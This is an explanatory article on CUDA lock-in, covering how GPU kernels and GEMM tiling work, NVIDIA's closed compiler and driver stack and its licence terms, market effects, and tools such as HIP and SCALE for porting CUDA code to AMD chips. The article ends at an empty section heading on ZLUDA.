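# CUDA lock-in and portable GPU kernel languages: how Triton and TileLang work, how fast they run, and what they change

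## GPU kernels and the software beneath an AI model

CUDA is NVIDIA's proprietary platform for programming its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. It includes a language based on C++, a compiler, libraries of ready-made routines, tools for measuring performance, and the driver that connects the GPU to the rest of the computer. Developers wrote and tuned most AI software for CUDA first, and CUDA programs don't run unmodified on other makers' chips. Switching to AMD's chips, or to chips a company designs itself, therefore takes engineering time and often makes the software slower, a problem usually called CUDA lock-in.

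A kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on an accelerator (a GPU or a custom AI chip) and performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Kernel languages such as Triton and TileLang let a programmer write a kernel once, at a higher level than CUDA C++, and compile it for chips from several makers. Whether the compiled kernel is fast enough to be useful depends on hardware details that most people who build models never see.

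### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

PyTorch is the Python framework in which most researchers write their models. When it runs the line `C = torch.matmul(A, B)` on matrices already in the GPU's memory, it first has to find the right code for the device. Its C++ tensor library, ATen, works from a central file that lists each operation with its implementations. The entry for addition, for example, has separate functions for the CPU, for CUDA and for Apple's GPUs (Red Hat, 2026). Along the way, a layer called autograd checks whether training will need a gradient for this operation and, if so, records the operation (Red Hat, *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive*, 2026).

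For a matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA GPU, PyTorch calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of tuned kernels. CloudRift profiled a plain `torch.matmul` on an RTX 5090 and found that it called cuBLAS directly. The name of the 16-bit kernel that ran included the dimensions 128 by 64, the size of the piece of the result that one group of threads computes. cuBLAS contains many matrix multiplication kernels. According to NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide*, it uses a heuristic to choose one based on the matrix dimensions. On AMD GPUs, the call goes to a different library, hipBLASLt. In an example from AMD's *Optimizing GEMM + Activation on CDNA4 with TLX*, hipBLASLt chose a kernel that computes the result in pieces of 192 by 256.

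PyTorch can also generate a kernel. Its compiler, `torch.compile`, can gather candidate kernels from cuBLAS, Triton templates, and NVIDIA's CUTLASS and CuteDSL toolkits, then time them on the GPU in use and keep the fastest. PyTorch's *Generating State-of-the-Art GEMMs with TorchInductor's CuteDSL backend* explains this procedure, known as autotuning.

A compiler has to turn a kernel's source code into machine code. NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform* describes the two steps this takes on NVIDIA's platform. First, a compiler produces PTX, a documented low-level instruction language that no chip executes directly. Then a second NVIDIA tool translates the PTX into machine code for a particular generation of GPU. A program or library can include machine code for several generations and a copy of the PTX, which the driver translates at run time if the GPU is newer than the program.

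The driver also handles the launch. Finn's *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel* follows a kernel that adds two vectors of about a million numbers on an RTX 4090. At the first launch, the driver copied the machine code into the GPU's memory. It then wrote a descriptor into a queue in the computer's main memory, giving the number of threads, the registers and shared memory they needed, and the addresses of the code and its arguments. Finally, it wrote a token to a GPU register called the doorbell, and the GPU fetched the descriptor and began work while the CPU carried on. Part of this path runs through `libcuda`, a closed-source NVIDIA library.

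### How a GPU runs a kernel

A kernel's code describes the work of one thread, and launching the kernel starts thousands or millions of threads that run the same code. The programmer groups them into blocks, and each block runs on a single streaming multiprocessor, the unit from which NVIDIA builds its GPUs. The H200 has 132 of them, according to NVIDIA's *CUDA Programming and Optimization* (2024). Blocks can run in any order, so with few exceptions one block must not depend on another's results. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* explains that this rule lets the same launch run on a GPU with one multiprocessor or with thousands.

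The hardware groups the threads in a block into warps of 32. A warp executes one common instruction at a time. If its threads take different branches of the code, the warp runs each branch in turn while the threads that did not take it sit idle. AMD's *Hardware implementation* describes the same arrangement in AMD's GPUs, with compute units in place of multiprocessors and wavefronts in place of warps. AMD's data-centre GPUs long used wavefronts of 64 threads, up to and including the MI355X. The MI455X, which AMD dates to 23 July 2026, has wavefronts of 32 threads. AMD says this change reduces the penalty for branching and makes it easier to fit kernels to the hardware.

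Memory comes in layers, and the fast layers are small. Each thread has its own registers. Threads in a block also have shared memory (AMD calls it local data share), which is on the multiprocessor and which the program fills and empties explicitly. An H200 multiprocessor has 256 KiB of registers and another 256 KiB that it divides between shared memory and a first-level (L1) cache. All multiprocessors use a common 50 MB second-level (L2) cache. The off-chip memory behind it holds 141 GB and delivers 4.8 terabytes per second. When neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, AMD's hardware can merge 64 requests into as few as four to eight. Scattered reads can cut the effective bandwidth by a factor of 16 or more.

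Most of the arithmetic takes place in matrix units, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores and AMD calls Matrix Cores. One instruction multiplies two small blocks of numbers and adds the product to a running total. In an example from AMD's documentation, the instruction multiplies a 16-by-4 block by a 4-by-16 block, which takes 1,024 multiply-adds. AMD says its matrix units are up to 16 times as fast as its ordinary vector units. At these speeds, it is hard to supply data fast enough to keep the units busy.

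### A 4096-cubed multiplication, step by step

Programmers call a matrix multiplication of this kind a GEMM, for general matrix multiplication. Let A have M rows and K columns, and B have K rows and N columns. The result C has M × N entries, and each is a sum of K products, so computing C takes MNK multiply-adds, or 2MNK operations. When all three dimensions are 4096, that is about 137 billion operations. The methods below do not change this number.

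They do change the amount of data fetched from memory. Suppose each thread computes one entry of C and fetches every number it needs from off-chip memory. Each multiply-add then requires fetching two numbers, which at 16 bits (two bytes) each comes to 4MNK bytes in total, or about 275 GB. A and B together occupy only 67 MB, so the kernel would fetch each element 4,096 times.

The remedy is tiling. A block of threads takes responsibility for a rectangular tile of C, b_M rows by b_N columns. It steps along the K dimension, and at each step it loads a slice of A and a slice of B into shared memory and uses them for the whole tile. Each number from A now serves b_N columns, and each number from B serves b_M rows. One tile of C needs K(b_M + b_N) numbers in all, and there are MN/(b_M b_N) tiles, so the traffic falls to

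2MNK(1/b_M + 1/b_N) bytes.

For 128 by 128 tiles, this gives 1,024 tiles at 2.1 MB each, or about 2.1 GB in total, 128 times less than before. NVIDIA's *Efficient GEMM in CUDA* shows the same tiling repeated within each block. The block's tile splits into smaller tiles for each warp, which move from shared memory to registers, and these split again into pieces the size of one matrix instruction.

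Whether 2.1 GB is little enough depends on the ratio between a chip's arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a report from Meta and AMD on training with AMD chips, lists AMD's MI350X at 2,300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 8 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's B200 is nearly identical, at 2,250 trillion operations and 8 terabytes per second. On the MI350X, a kernel therefore has to perform about 288 operations for each byte it loads (2,300 trillion divided by 8 trillion), or else memory bandwidth limits its speed.

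This is the roofline model, in which a kernel can run no faster than the lower of two limits: the chip's peak arithmetic rate, or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the kernel's operations per byte. kathsucurry (2025) describes the usual plot, with operations per byte on the horizontal axis and achievable throughput on the vertical axis. At its peak arithmetic rate, the MI350X would take 60 microseconds to do the 4096-cubed multiplication. The loading times below should be compared with that figure. Writing C adds a further 34 MB of memory traffic in every case.

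| How the kernel loads A and B | Data loaded | Operations per byte | Time at 8 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reuse on the chip | 275 GB | 0.5 | 34,400 µs |
| 128 × 128 tiles, no help from caches | 2.1 GB | 64 | 268 µs |
| 128 × 128 tiles, L2 cache serves 81% | 0.40 GB | 341 | 50 µs |
| Each input matrix loaded once | 0.07 GB | 2,048 | 8 µs |

Tiling alone leaves the kernel at 22% of peak. The rest of the gain comes from the caches, because blocks working on neighbouring tiles at the same time need many of the same slices. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the share of loads that a cache can serve. For square tiles, with the blocks that use one cache arranged M_C by N_C, it reduces to 1 − (M_C + N_C)/(2 M_C N_C). On the MI350X, each group of 32 compute units has its own L2 cache. With blocks arranged 8 by 4, that cache can serve 81% of loads, and loading then takes slightly less time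 than the arithmetic, even before the chip's last-level cache serves some of the remaining loads. The order in which a kernel hands out its tiles therefore affects its speed, though not its result.

Larger tiles would cut the traffic further, but a tile's running totals have to fit in a multiprocessor's registers. At 32 bits each, the totals for a 128 by 128 tile take 64 KiB, a quarter of the registers in an H200 multiprocessor. A 256 by 256 tile would take all of them. Larger tiles also mean there are fewer to divide among the multiprocessors, which can leave the work unevenly spread. In an NVIDIA example on an A100, which has 108 multiprocessors, widening one matrix from 1,536 to 1,544 columns raised the number of tiles from 108 to 117. Nine tiles had to wait for a second round, and the running time roughly doubled.

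Some multiplications are limited by memory whatever tile the kernel uses. When one of the matrices is a single vector, the kernel performs less than one operation per byte, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. NVIDIA's guide also gives the example of a GEMM of 8192 by 128 by 8192, which reaches at most 124 operations per byte. That is just under the 139 that a V100, an older NVIDIA GPU, needs to be limited by arithmetic instead of memory. The B200 and the MI350X need about twice as many, so data movement limits a wider range of matrix shapes on these current chips than on the V100.

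### Moving data and computing at the same time

In the roofline model, loading and arithmetic overlap completely. If they ran one after the other, the 50 and 60 microseconds in the example would add up to 110. GPUs normally achieve the overlap by keeping many warps on each multiprocessor. When one warp is waiting for memory, the scheduler issues an instruction from another. Switching takes no extra time because every warp's registers stay on the chip, as NVIDIA's *Advanced Kernel Programming* explains. A GEMM kernel benefits less from this than most kernels because its running totals typically take up at least half of each thread's registers, so few warps fit on a multiprocessor.

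Programmers therefore build the overlap into the kernel. The simplest way is to keep two buffers in shared memory and compute on one while the next slices load into the other. Zhang and colleagues model the time for one tile as the sum of three terms: the time for the first load, the number of steps along K multiplied by the load time or the compute time per step, whichever is longer, and the time for the final store. When K is large, the middle term accounts for most of the total.

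NVIDIA has added hardware to overlap data movement with computation. Its Ampere generation introduced asynchronous copies, which move data from off-chip to shared memory while the threads that requested them do other work. The next data-centre generation, Hopper, added asynchronous matrix instructions and the Tensor Memory Accelerator, a unit that moves whole tiles. These encouraged warp specialisation, in which the warps of one block do different jobs. Producer warps wait for an empty buffer and start a copy into it. A hardware barrier signals when the data has arrived, and consumer warps then run the matrix instructions and release the buffer for the next load.

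A kernel that relies on these features has no direct equivalent on a chip without them. AMD's MI355X lacks both the tile-copying unit and a hardware barrier between producers and consumers, so FlashAttention-3, a kernel that uses such features to compute a transformer's attention step, does not port to it directly (*ZYFA*, 2026). The newer MI455X narrows the hardware gap with its own asynchronous copying unit, the Tensor Data Mover, but software still has to address each maker's unit differently.

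### Measuring efficiency and portability

A kernel's performance is commonly stated either as a percentage of the chip's peak arithmetic rate or as a percentage of the fastest known kernel's speed, and the two can give quite different impressions. Suppose a kernel finishes the 4096-cubed multiplication on an MI350X in 80 microseconds, which is 75% of the chip's peak rate. If the fastest known kernel takes 72 microseconds, the same kernel runs at 90% of the best known speed.

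The share of peak measures a kernel against the chip's maximum speed. Real kernels fall short of that maximum, which itself depends on power and clock speed. Meta, for example, runs its B200s at 750 watts, while NVIDIA's general design allows 1,000. For a memory-limited kernel, peak memory bandwidth is the sensible reference. The share of the best known kernel's speed is closer to what a user would lose by switching, but a weak reference kernel makes the test easier. Zhang and colleagues consider AMD's library less mature than cuBLAS on irregular matrix shapes, so matching the vendor library may be an easier test on AMD's chips than on NVIDIA's.

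A kernel is functionally portable if the same source gives correct results on different chips, and performance-portable if it also runs close to the best achievable speed on each. Functional portability is much easier to achieve. Zhang and colleagues report that automatic translation makes most CUDA programs run on AMD GPUs with little manual work, but performance remains a challenge. For instance, code that assumes a warp size of 32 will probably run below its potential on GPUs with 64-thread wavefronts.

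*TileLang* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists four things a programmer has to decide by hand for a kernel to reach peak speed: which threads handle which part of a tile, how the data is laid out in memory, which special instructions to use, and how to overlap copying with computing. All four depend on the chip. In the 4096-cubed example, tiles of 256 by 128 make 512 pieces of work. At one tile per unit, the MI350X finishes them in two full rounds on its 256 compute units, while the B200, with 148 multiprocessors, needs a fourth round in which 80 of them are idle. If the kernel also keeps four buffers in shared memory, each holding slices 64 deep, it needs 192 KiB. That fits in a B200 multiprocessor, which has 256 KB, but not in an MI350X compute unit, which has 160 KB, so the kernel would not start there. Three buffers would fit but allow less overlap. In CUDA C++ the programmer usually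 fixes such numbers in the source, whereas a kernel language can leave more of them to a compiler or an autotuner that chooses them for each chip.

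## How CUDA ties programs to NVIDIA chips

A CUDA kernel depends on NVIDIA's language, compiler, libraries, profiling tools and driver, and on people who know how to use them. A programmer moving the kernel to another maker's chip can change its tile sizes in an afternoon, but replacing the software and expertise takes much longer. NVIDIA has been building up both for nearly twenty years.

CUDA grew out of Brook, a language Ian Buck developed as a doctoral student at Stanford to run general calculations on graphics chips. Before Brook, programmers mostly had to express such calculations as graphics work. NVIDIA hired Buck in 2004, and he and John Nickolls, the company's director of architecture for GPU computing, turned Brook into CUDA. NVIDIA released it in February 2007. Early users worked in fields such as computational biology and cryptography, and by 2015 NVIDIA was increasingly developing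 CUDA for machine learning. Chris Lattner, who heads the competing software company Modular, considers this long history a burden as well as a strength. In 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report, he compares CUDA to trying to fit Microsoft Windows onto a phone.

NVIDIA released CUDA 13.5 on 4 November 2026, with production support for its Vera Rubin chips (NVIDIA, 2026). The release also lets jobs on a shared GPU borrow multiprocessors from an idle partition. A cloud company that builds its scheduler around this feature has one more thing to replace if it leaves NVIDIA. Programs compiled for one version of CUDA keep working with later drivers, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.2 Update 1*. This helps customers, but it also lets old CUDA code stay in use and accumulate. However, CUDA 13 dropped support for GPUs older than the Turing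 generation of 2018.

### From source code to machine code

NVIDIA's compiler command, `nvcc`, runs several other programs in turn. Finn kept the intermediate files from his vector addition to see what each program did. An ordinary C++ compiler handled the CPU code. For the GPU code, `cicc`, which NVIDIA built on the open-source compiler framework LLVM, produced the PTX. Then `ptxas` turned the PTX into machine code, called SASS.

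PTX assumes an unlimited supply of registers, so `ptxas` has to fit the program into the registers the chip has. It can also combine several instructions into one. In Finn's example, finding the address of one number took three PTX instructions, which converted a pointer, multiplied the index by four and added the result to the pointer. The machine code did all this in a single instruction. `ptxas` can also split one instruction into several. *SFU-Sim* (2026) gives the example of an approximate sine, which is one instruction in PTX but two in machine code, a multiplication that scales the input and then the sine itself.

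The machine code also contains timing information. According to *basalt*, an independent assembler for some of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, 21 of the 128 bits in each instruction control scheduling, including how many cycles to wait before the next instruction. If the wait is too short, the GPU can read an old value from a register and return a wrong answer with no error message. Anyone who writes a replacement for `ptxas` has to get these waits right without a manual.

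The driver performs the last steps. It includes the closed-source `libcuda`, which runs inside each program, and a module that runs inside the operating system. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) reports that NVIDIA published the module's source code in 2022. NVIDIA also publishes header files that describe some of the hardware's registers. The developers of Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, work from these files, according to Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*.

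| Part of the path | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA C++ | Source language | Documented; the open-source compiler Clang also accepts it |
| `cicc` | Turns GPU code into PTX | Closed, built on open-source LLVM |
| PTX | Describes the program for many NVIDIA chips | Documented |
| `ptxas` | Turns PTX into machine code | Closed |
| SASS | Runs on one generation of chips | Encoding undocumented, though NVIDIA's tools print it as text |
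| `libcuda` | Prepares commands for the GPU | Closed |
| Operating-system module | Gives programs access to the GPU | Open source since 2022 |
| GPU firmware | Manages the chip from inside | Closed, with a signature that the chip checks |

Opening the closed parts wouldn't by itself make a CUDA program run on an AMD chip, because AMD's chips use different instructions. It would help people who want to run NVIDIA's chips without NVIDIA's software, or to learn how its fastest kernels work. For now, researchers often have to find such details by experiment. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (2026) describes small test programs, written directly in machine instructions, that measure how a GPU's caches behave. The researchers ran them on four NVIDIA chips from three generations to recover details their simulator needed.

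### What a user gives up by leaving

Plain CUDA C++ is the easiest layer to port. It adds a few things to C++, such as a notation for launching kernels and functions that allocate GPU memory and copy data into it. HIP, AMD's programming interface, has close equivalents for most of them. Porting is still difficult because there is so much code. Companies have built millions of lines of code and many internal procedures around CUDA, according to 凤凰网科技. To switch, they have to convert, test and retune whatever they still need.

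A developer who wants to support both NVIDIA's and AMD's chips may also end up maintaining two versions of a program. NHR Perflab's *SCALE Technical Presentation* (2026) promotes SCALE, a compiler that builds CUDA source code for AMD's chips. It lists seven projects, including the language-model program Llama.cpp, that run on AMD's chips through a separate HIP version, and eight more, including NVIDIA's CUTLASS toolkit, that run on them only with SCALE. The list is part of a sales pitch and may not be a fair sample, but maintaining a second version does add work every time the program changes.

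Some CUDA programs also contain PTX, which programmers insert when they want an instruction that C++ can't express. One example in the slides is `lop3`, which combines three numbers bit by bit according to any logical rule the programmer chooses. SCALE's compiler works out what the rule does and produces two ordinary AMD instructions, so the user loses almost nothing. Porting is harder when the PTX controls hardware that the other chip lacks, such as Hopper's tile-copying unit, because a programmer then has to redesign how the kernel moves its data.

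Users who switch to another company's chips lose NVIDIA's closed-source libraries. NVIDIA's *End User License Agreement* (2025) lets developers distribute cuBLAS, cuFFT (for Fourier transforms), cuSPARSE and cuSOLVER with their applications. These libraries come as compiled binaries, so developers can call the tuned kernels but can't adapt them for another chip. The core of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library for neural-network operations such as convolution and attention, is closed too. AMD has its own versions of these libraries, so a user who switches to AMD would mostly lose speed on particular matrix shapes and some less common functions.

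NCCL, the library that moves data between GPUs during training, is different because NVIDIA publishes its source code. AMD based its own library, RCCL, on that code. A user who leaves NVIDIA keeps most of the functions but loses NCCL's tuning for NVIDIA's links and switches, and has to repeat full-scale testing on the new system. Faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together are expensive to find.

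Profilers and debuggers matter because a slow kernel usually gives no sign of why it is slow. NVIDIA's Nsight Systems shows a timeline of a whole program, and Nsight Compute examines a single kernel. Finn learned from Nsight Compute that his vector addition reserved 16 registers per thread, although its machine code names at most ten. AMD has profilers too, but they measure different hardware, so an engineer who knows which Nsight reading points to which problem has to learn this again for AMD.

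A CUDA program also needs an NVIDIA driver compatible with its version of the toolkit. Since CUDA 13.4, Linux users have had to install the two separately, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's *CUDA Toolkit 13.5*. Staff at large data centres learn which combinations work and how they fail. Little of this knowledge applies to another maker's driver, and code tuned at the level of NVIDIA's machine instructions doesn't transfer to another maker's chips at all.

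Sheon Han argues in a 2026 WIRED article, *CUDA Proves Nvidia Is a Software Company*, that very few good GPU kernel engineers exist and that NVIDIA employs many of them. Han gives no count, but a shortage would explain why a company with a large budget might still find it hard to switch to another chip. The engineers it needs must also know the new chip, which fewer people have worked with.

Finally, researchers who publish a faster method often release a kernel tuned for the NVIDIA chips they used, as with FlashAttention-3. Users of other chips have to wait for a port or write one, and until then they run an older, slower method. A company converts its existing code once, but the wait or the porting work recurs with each new method.

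### What the licence forbids

Three terms in NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence issued with CUDA 13.3 in May, affect users who want to move their programs to other companies' chips. The first bars them from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling any part of the CUDA toolkit. The second bars them from reverse engineering the toolkit's output, such as PTX and machine code, "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". The third limits the whole licence to developing applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs".

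By November 2020, the licence already banned reverse engineering the SDK (NVIDIA (2020)), but the term about translation came later. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* found the term in the licence installed with CUDA 11.6 but not in those for 11.4 and 11.5. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Halts The Use of CUDA On Other Platforms* dates it to 2021 and describes it as a ban on using translation layers to run CUDA on other platforms.

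That description is broader than the licence's text. Developers keep all rights to their own applications, and CUDA source code they write is not output of the SDK. Under this wording, they may rewrite a program in HIP or compile the same source for an AMD chip with another company's compiler. The translation term also doesn't stop programmers from disassembling a kernel to make it faster on an NVIDIA chip, and NVIDIA supplies a tool for this. The term applies most clearly to someone who takes a program already built with NVIDIA's compiler, works out what the compiled code does, and converts it for another chip. The best-known project in this area is ZLUDA, which runs compiled CUDA programs on AMD GPUs.

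How far a court would enforce these contract terms is uncertain, but they pose a greater risk to a company that sells a translation product than to a laboratory that ports its own source code. NVIDIA may also end a user's licence if the user takes part in a lawsuit against it over the SDK, or if NVIDIA decides to stop providing the SDK in a country.

### Rebuilding the stack for one chip

*Reverse Engineering the CUDA Software Stack* (Stapleton, 2026) describes CUDA++, a substitute for NVIDIA's CUDA software that one engineer built by directing AI coding agents. It runs on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer with a GB10 chip. When a program runs, CUDA++ uses none of NVIDIA's compilers, PTX, `libcuda` or cuBLAS. Stapleton calls it a clean-room replacement, meaning that he wrote new code instead of copying NVIDIA's.

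The work had three parts. The first was writing a program of about 900 lines that replaces `libcuda`. It sets up memory and a command channel, then submits work through the open operating-system module. The second was recovering the encoding of the machine instructions. Stapleton compiled small test kernels with NVIDIA's compiler and studied the results, consulted an open-source compiler from Mesa, and ran experiments on the chip. To work out how the chip does arithmetic, he tried different models until one matched every bit of its output. The third was assembling the list of commands that launches a kernel, including the descriptor that tells the GPU what to run.

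The first kernel ran on 26 September 2026. By 2 October the project had finished its numerical tests, which covered 148 kernels for loading and storing data and nine mathematical functions. Each function was simple enough to test on all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible 32-bit inputs. On 21 October, the software ran a 35-billion-parameter language model without any CUDA library loaded in its process, and the output was identical to that of an exact reference calculation on the CPU.

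Using CUDA++'s own test programs, Stapleton measured top speeds of 115 trillion operations per second on the matrix units and 195 gigabytes per second when reading memory. These results show that the software can make heavy use of the hardware, but a user deciding whether to switch would need to see the same model timed on Stapleton's software and on NVIDIA's.

CUDA++ still depends on NVIDIA. It uses NVIDIA's open operating-system module and NVIDIA's firmware, which nobody else can replace because the chip checks its signature. NVIDIA's compiler was one of the sources for the instruction encoding. A new generation of chips can change that encoding, and someone would then have to repeat part of the work. Most importantly, CUDA++ users still need NVIDIA's hardware, so a company that wants to buy AMD's chips gains little from it directly. CUDA++ does weaken the case that secrecy protects the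 lower layers of CUDA, since an engineer with AI agents recovered enough of them to run a large model within about a month of the first kernel.

### How users, libraries and chip sales reinforce each other

NVIDIA offers the CUDA toolkit for free and makes its money on hardware. Developers choose NVIDIA's chips because the libraries they need already run there, and the code they publish gives other developers a reason to choose the same chips. NVIDIA uses the revenue to pay engineers to write more libraries and to develop new hardware that those libraries can use from the start.

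In CUDA 13.5, for example, NVIDIA added a routine that picks the largest values from many lists at once. According to the notes on that version, FlashInfer, an open-source library for running language models, already includes the routine, so someone who installs FlashInfer on an NVIDIA chip benefits without writing any CUDA. Users also send NVIDIA bug reports and requests, and the licence gives the company a permanent right to use them without payment.

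NVIDIA's large and predictable sales also help it secure supply. According to third-party notes on an April 2026 interview with Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, chip factories and memory makers invest on NVIDIA's behalf because they trust it to sell what they produce (*Jensen Huang — “Will Nvidia’s moat persist?”* (2026)). A competitor with fewer customers may struggle to secure supply even if its software is good.

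The loop is weakest where users don't write CUDA themselves. A line such as `torch.matmul` works on both NVIDIA and AMD chips, so research code written in PyTorch doesn't have to change, as long as somebody has written the lower-level software for each chip. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have spent years writing this software for their own chips. They can fund it from their other businesses and test it on large internal workloads, so they don't need to attract outside developers first.

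### Better product or costly exit

NVIDIA says customers stay because its products are better. In the interview, Huang claimed that NVIDIA's systems give the best performance in the world for the total cost of buying, powering and operating them. He added that a data centre with a fixed power supply earns the most from the chips that produce the most output per watt. He challenged the teams behind Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU chips to publish results on InferenceMAX, a benchmark for running AI models, and predicted that they wouldn't. NVIDIA also told Business Insider that the growing use of AI models and agents makes closely matched hardware and software more valuable.

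Internal Amazon documents described CUDA as a major obstacle to the adoption of Trainium and Inferentia, the company's two lines of AI chips, according to earlier Business Insider reporting cited by 凤凰网科技. Amazon's chip teams have a reason to blame a competitor's software for weak sales, but internal documents are better evidence than a public complaint. Marshall Choy of Rebellions, a South Korean chip company, also has a commercial interest in the question. He told Business Insider that CUDA is no longer the deciding factor for inference (running trained models), because buyers there care more about running AI profitably than about top speed.

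Some buyers may stay with NVIDIA for quality and others because they are locked in, meaning they would choose another chip if switching took no work. Market share includes both groups, so it doesn't show how many buyers are locked in. It also depends on which company had chips to deliver.

Benchmarks help only if they separate the hardware's performance from the maturity of its software. Suppose a competing chip produces 40% less output per dollar than NVIDIA's on the day it arrives, and 5% more after six months of tuning. The first result mostly reflects immature software, and the second better reflects the hardware. If the chip were still 40% behind after the same engineers had spent as long on it as on NVIDIA's, Huang's explanation would look much stronger. The comparison must also cover the whole workload, since a chip can outperform NVIDIA's on matrix multiplication but lose that advantage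 in communication.

New companies have no old CUDA code, so if they choose NVIDIA about as often as established users with similar needs, the cost of converting old code probably isn't the main reason users choose it. Other people's code could still influence the choice. A new company may pick NVIDIA because the research it wants to use appears there first, and for that company the available software is part of what makes the product better. NVIDIA paid for some of that software, but outside developers wrote much of the rest because so many people already had NVIDIA's chips. Economists call this a network effect, and it can keep a supplier ahead even when a competitor's chip is as good.

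The best evidence would be how buyers behave when switching becomes easier. Suppose a tool makes a class of programs run well on several makers' chips. If buyers who use NVIDIA's chips for those programs then start to leave or win lower prices, the difficulty of switching had been holding them. If they stay and keep paying the same prices while other chips are available, quality is the better explanation.

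## Translating existing CUDA programs for other chips

A company can switch from NVIDIA GPUs without rewriting all its CUDA code. Its programmers can translate the source into HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA C++, and maintain the translated code. They can also keep the CUDA source and compile it for an AMD chip with SCALE. If they have only the compiled program, ZLUDA can replace NVIDIA's driver library and translate the GPU code when the program runs. These tools mostly target AMD, whose GPUs are similar enough to NVIDIA's that a kernel designed for CUDA can also work on them.

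### Why OpenCL and SYCL didn't replace CUDA

Chip makers first tried shared standards. The Khronos Group, an industry consortium, published OpenCL in 2008, and NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all supported it. An OpenCL program could run on any of their chips, but developers had to rewrite their CUDA programs to use it and gave up some control over the hardware. ZLUDA's *Quick start* lists features that neither OpenCL nor Vulkan, a graphics and computing standard, makes available, including inline assembly, rounding modes and some operations among groups of threads. Calls to cuBLAS and cuDNN are also hard to convert to either standard.

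SYCL, a later Khronos standard, lets programmers write CPU and GPU code together in C++, as CUDA does. Intel's SYCLomatic converts about 90% of a CUDA program to SYCL and leaves the rest for programmers to finish, according to TechSpot's *A tiny London startup built a CUDA compiler that reportedly beats AMD's* (2026). Getting the best speed from each chip often still requires a separate version of the code. Spectral Compute, which develops SCALE, told HPCwire that CUDA makes up about 80% of high-performance computing code. The company has an interest in a high figure, but even a much lower one would mean that most developers never moved to the standards.

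### Translating source code into HIP

AMD released HIP in April 2016 as part of the first version of ROCm, its GPU software platform, according to AMD's *ROCm 10.0*. Many HIP function names differ from their CUDA equivalents only in the prefix, so `cudaMalloc` becomes `hipMalloc`. AMD's simplest translator, `hipify-perl`, therefore just replaces text. *Porting Cuda Codes to HIP*, a guide from the Pawsey supercomputing centre, illustrates this with a command that changes every "cuda" to "hip". Text replacement works for simple programs but catches few errors.

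A second tool, `hipify-clang`, parses the program into a syntax tree, which records how its parts fit together, then finds the CUDA constructs in the tree and rewrites them. It needs an installed CUDA toolkit, all the header files and settings the program uses, and source code without errors. In an example from AMD's *Using hipify-clang*, the tool converted all 40 CUDA references in a 174-line program in 0.41 seconds, changing 34 lines.

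Most of those references were to memory management and timing functions, which have direct equivalents in HIP. The conversion rate also doesn't measure whether the converted program gives correct results. A kernel written for warps of 32 threads may contain the plain number 32, which the conversion leaves unchanged because it isn't a reference to CUDA.

PyTorch's developers wrote their own rule-based translator, `hipify_torch`, and later released it separately. It rewrites a project's source files before compilation, so developers can maintain only the CUDA code and generate the HIP version for each build.

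After translation, a programmer builds the program with AMD's compiler, fixes the errors and builds it again. Some errors arise because CUDA has no formal specification, so in practice NVIDIA's `nvcc` defines the language. `nvcc` separates CPU code from GPU code early, whereas Clang, the basis of AMD's compiler, requires both to be valid in every pass. *Cross-Vendor GPU Programming* (Pavlidakis, Kitching and colleagues, 2025) explains that Clang can therefore reject programs that `nvcc` accepts. HIP also doesn't accept inline PTX, so programmers have to remove it or write a separate version for AMD. Meta uses AI agents for much of this repair work.

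AMD is still developing HIP and added new functions in ROCm 10.1.0, released on 5 October 2026 (AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (2026)). AMD lists CUDA 13.2 as the latest version that `hipify-clang` supports, but NVIDIA has since released newer ones. Code that uses the newest CUDA features may need manual work until `hipify-clang` supports them.

### Compiling CUDA source with SCALE

SCALE compiles unmodified CUDA source code. Spectral Compute built it on Clang and added a mode that imitates `nvcc`, even accepting code that Clang would otherwise reject. SCALE converts the kernels and any inline PTX into LLVM's intermediate representation, the form a program takes inside the compiler. LLVM's AMD backend then turns this into machine code for AMD's chips. Spectral Compute also wrote its own versions of CUDA's runtime and driver functions. Calls to cuBLAS go to AMD's equivalent library.

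Many CUDA programs check the GPU's version number to decide which features to use. AMD labels its chips with names such as gfx1030, which would break these checks, so SCALE reports an NVIDIA version number for each AMD chip.

In early 2025, SCALE covered 47% of CUDA's runtime functions, 22% of its driver functions and 80% of its mathematical functions. This was enough for Pavlidakis and colleagues, who work at Spectral Compute, to build thirteen CUDA projects for AMD GPUs, because most programs use only a small part of CUDA. They compared SCALE with HIP on Rodinia, a suite of mostly small scientific programs that dates from 2009. On a consumer AMD GPU, the two were about equally fast, and SCALE was sometimes faster. SCALE was slower on the password-recovery program hashcat and on Llama.cpp, and the team had not yet found the cause.

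Spectral Compute now advertises SCALE as 5.94 times as fast as HIP on AMD GPUs and as fast as NVIDIA's compiler on NVIDIA GPUs. According to TechSpot, gains of nearly six times occur only in some cases. In those cases, the HIP version must have left most of the chip's speed unused, which makes it a weak baseline. A user considering a switch would learn more from a comparison with kernels that engineers tuned for AMD.

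Spectral Compute released version 1.5.1 of SCALE in February 2026. SCALE is free for research and other non-commercial use, but businesses need a paid licence. The main gap for AI companies was PyTorch, which Spectral Compute listed as unsupported, with support expected early in the second quarter of 2026.

### Running compiled programs with ZLUDA

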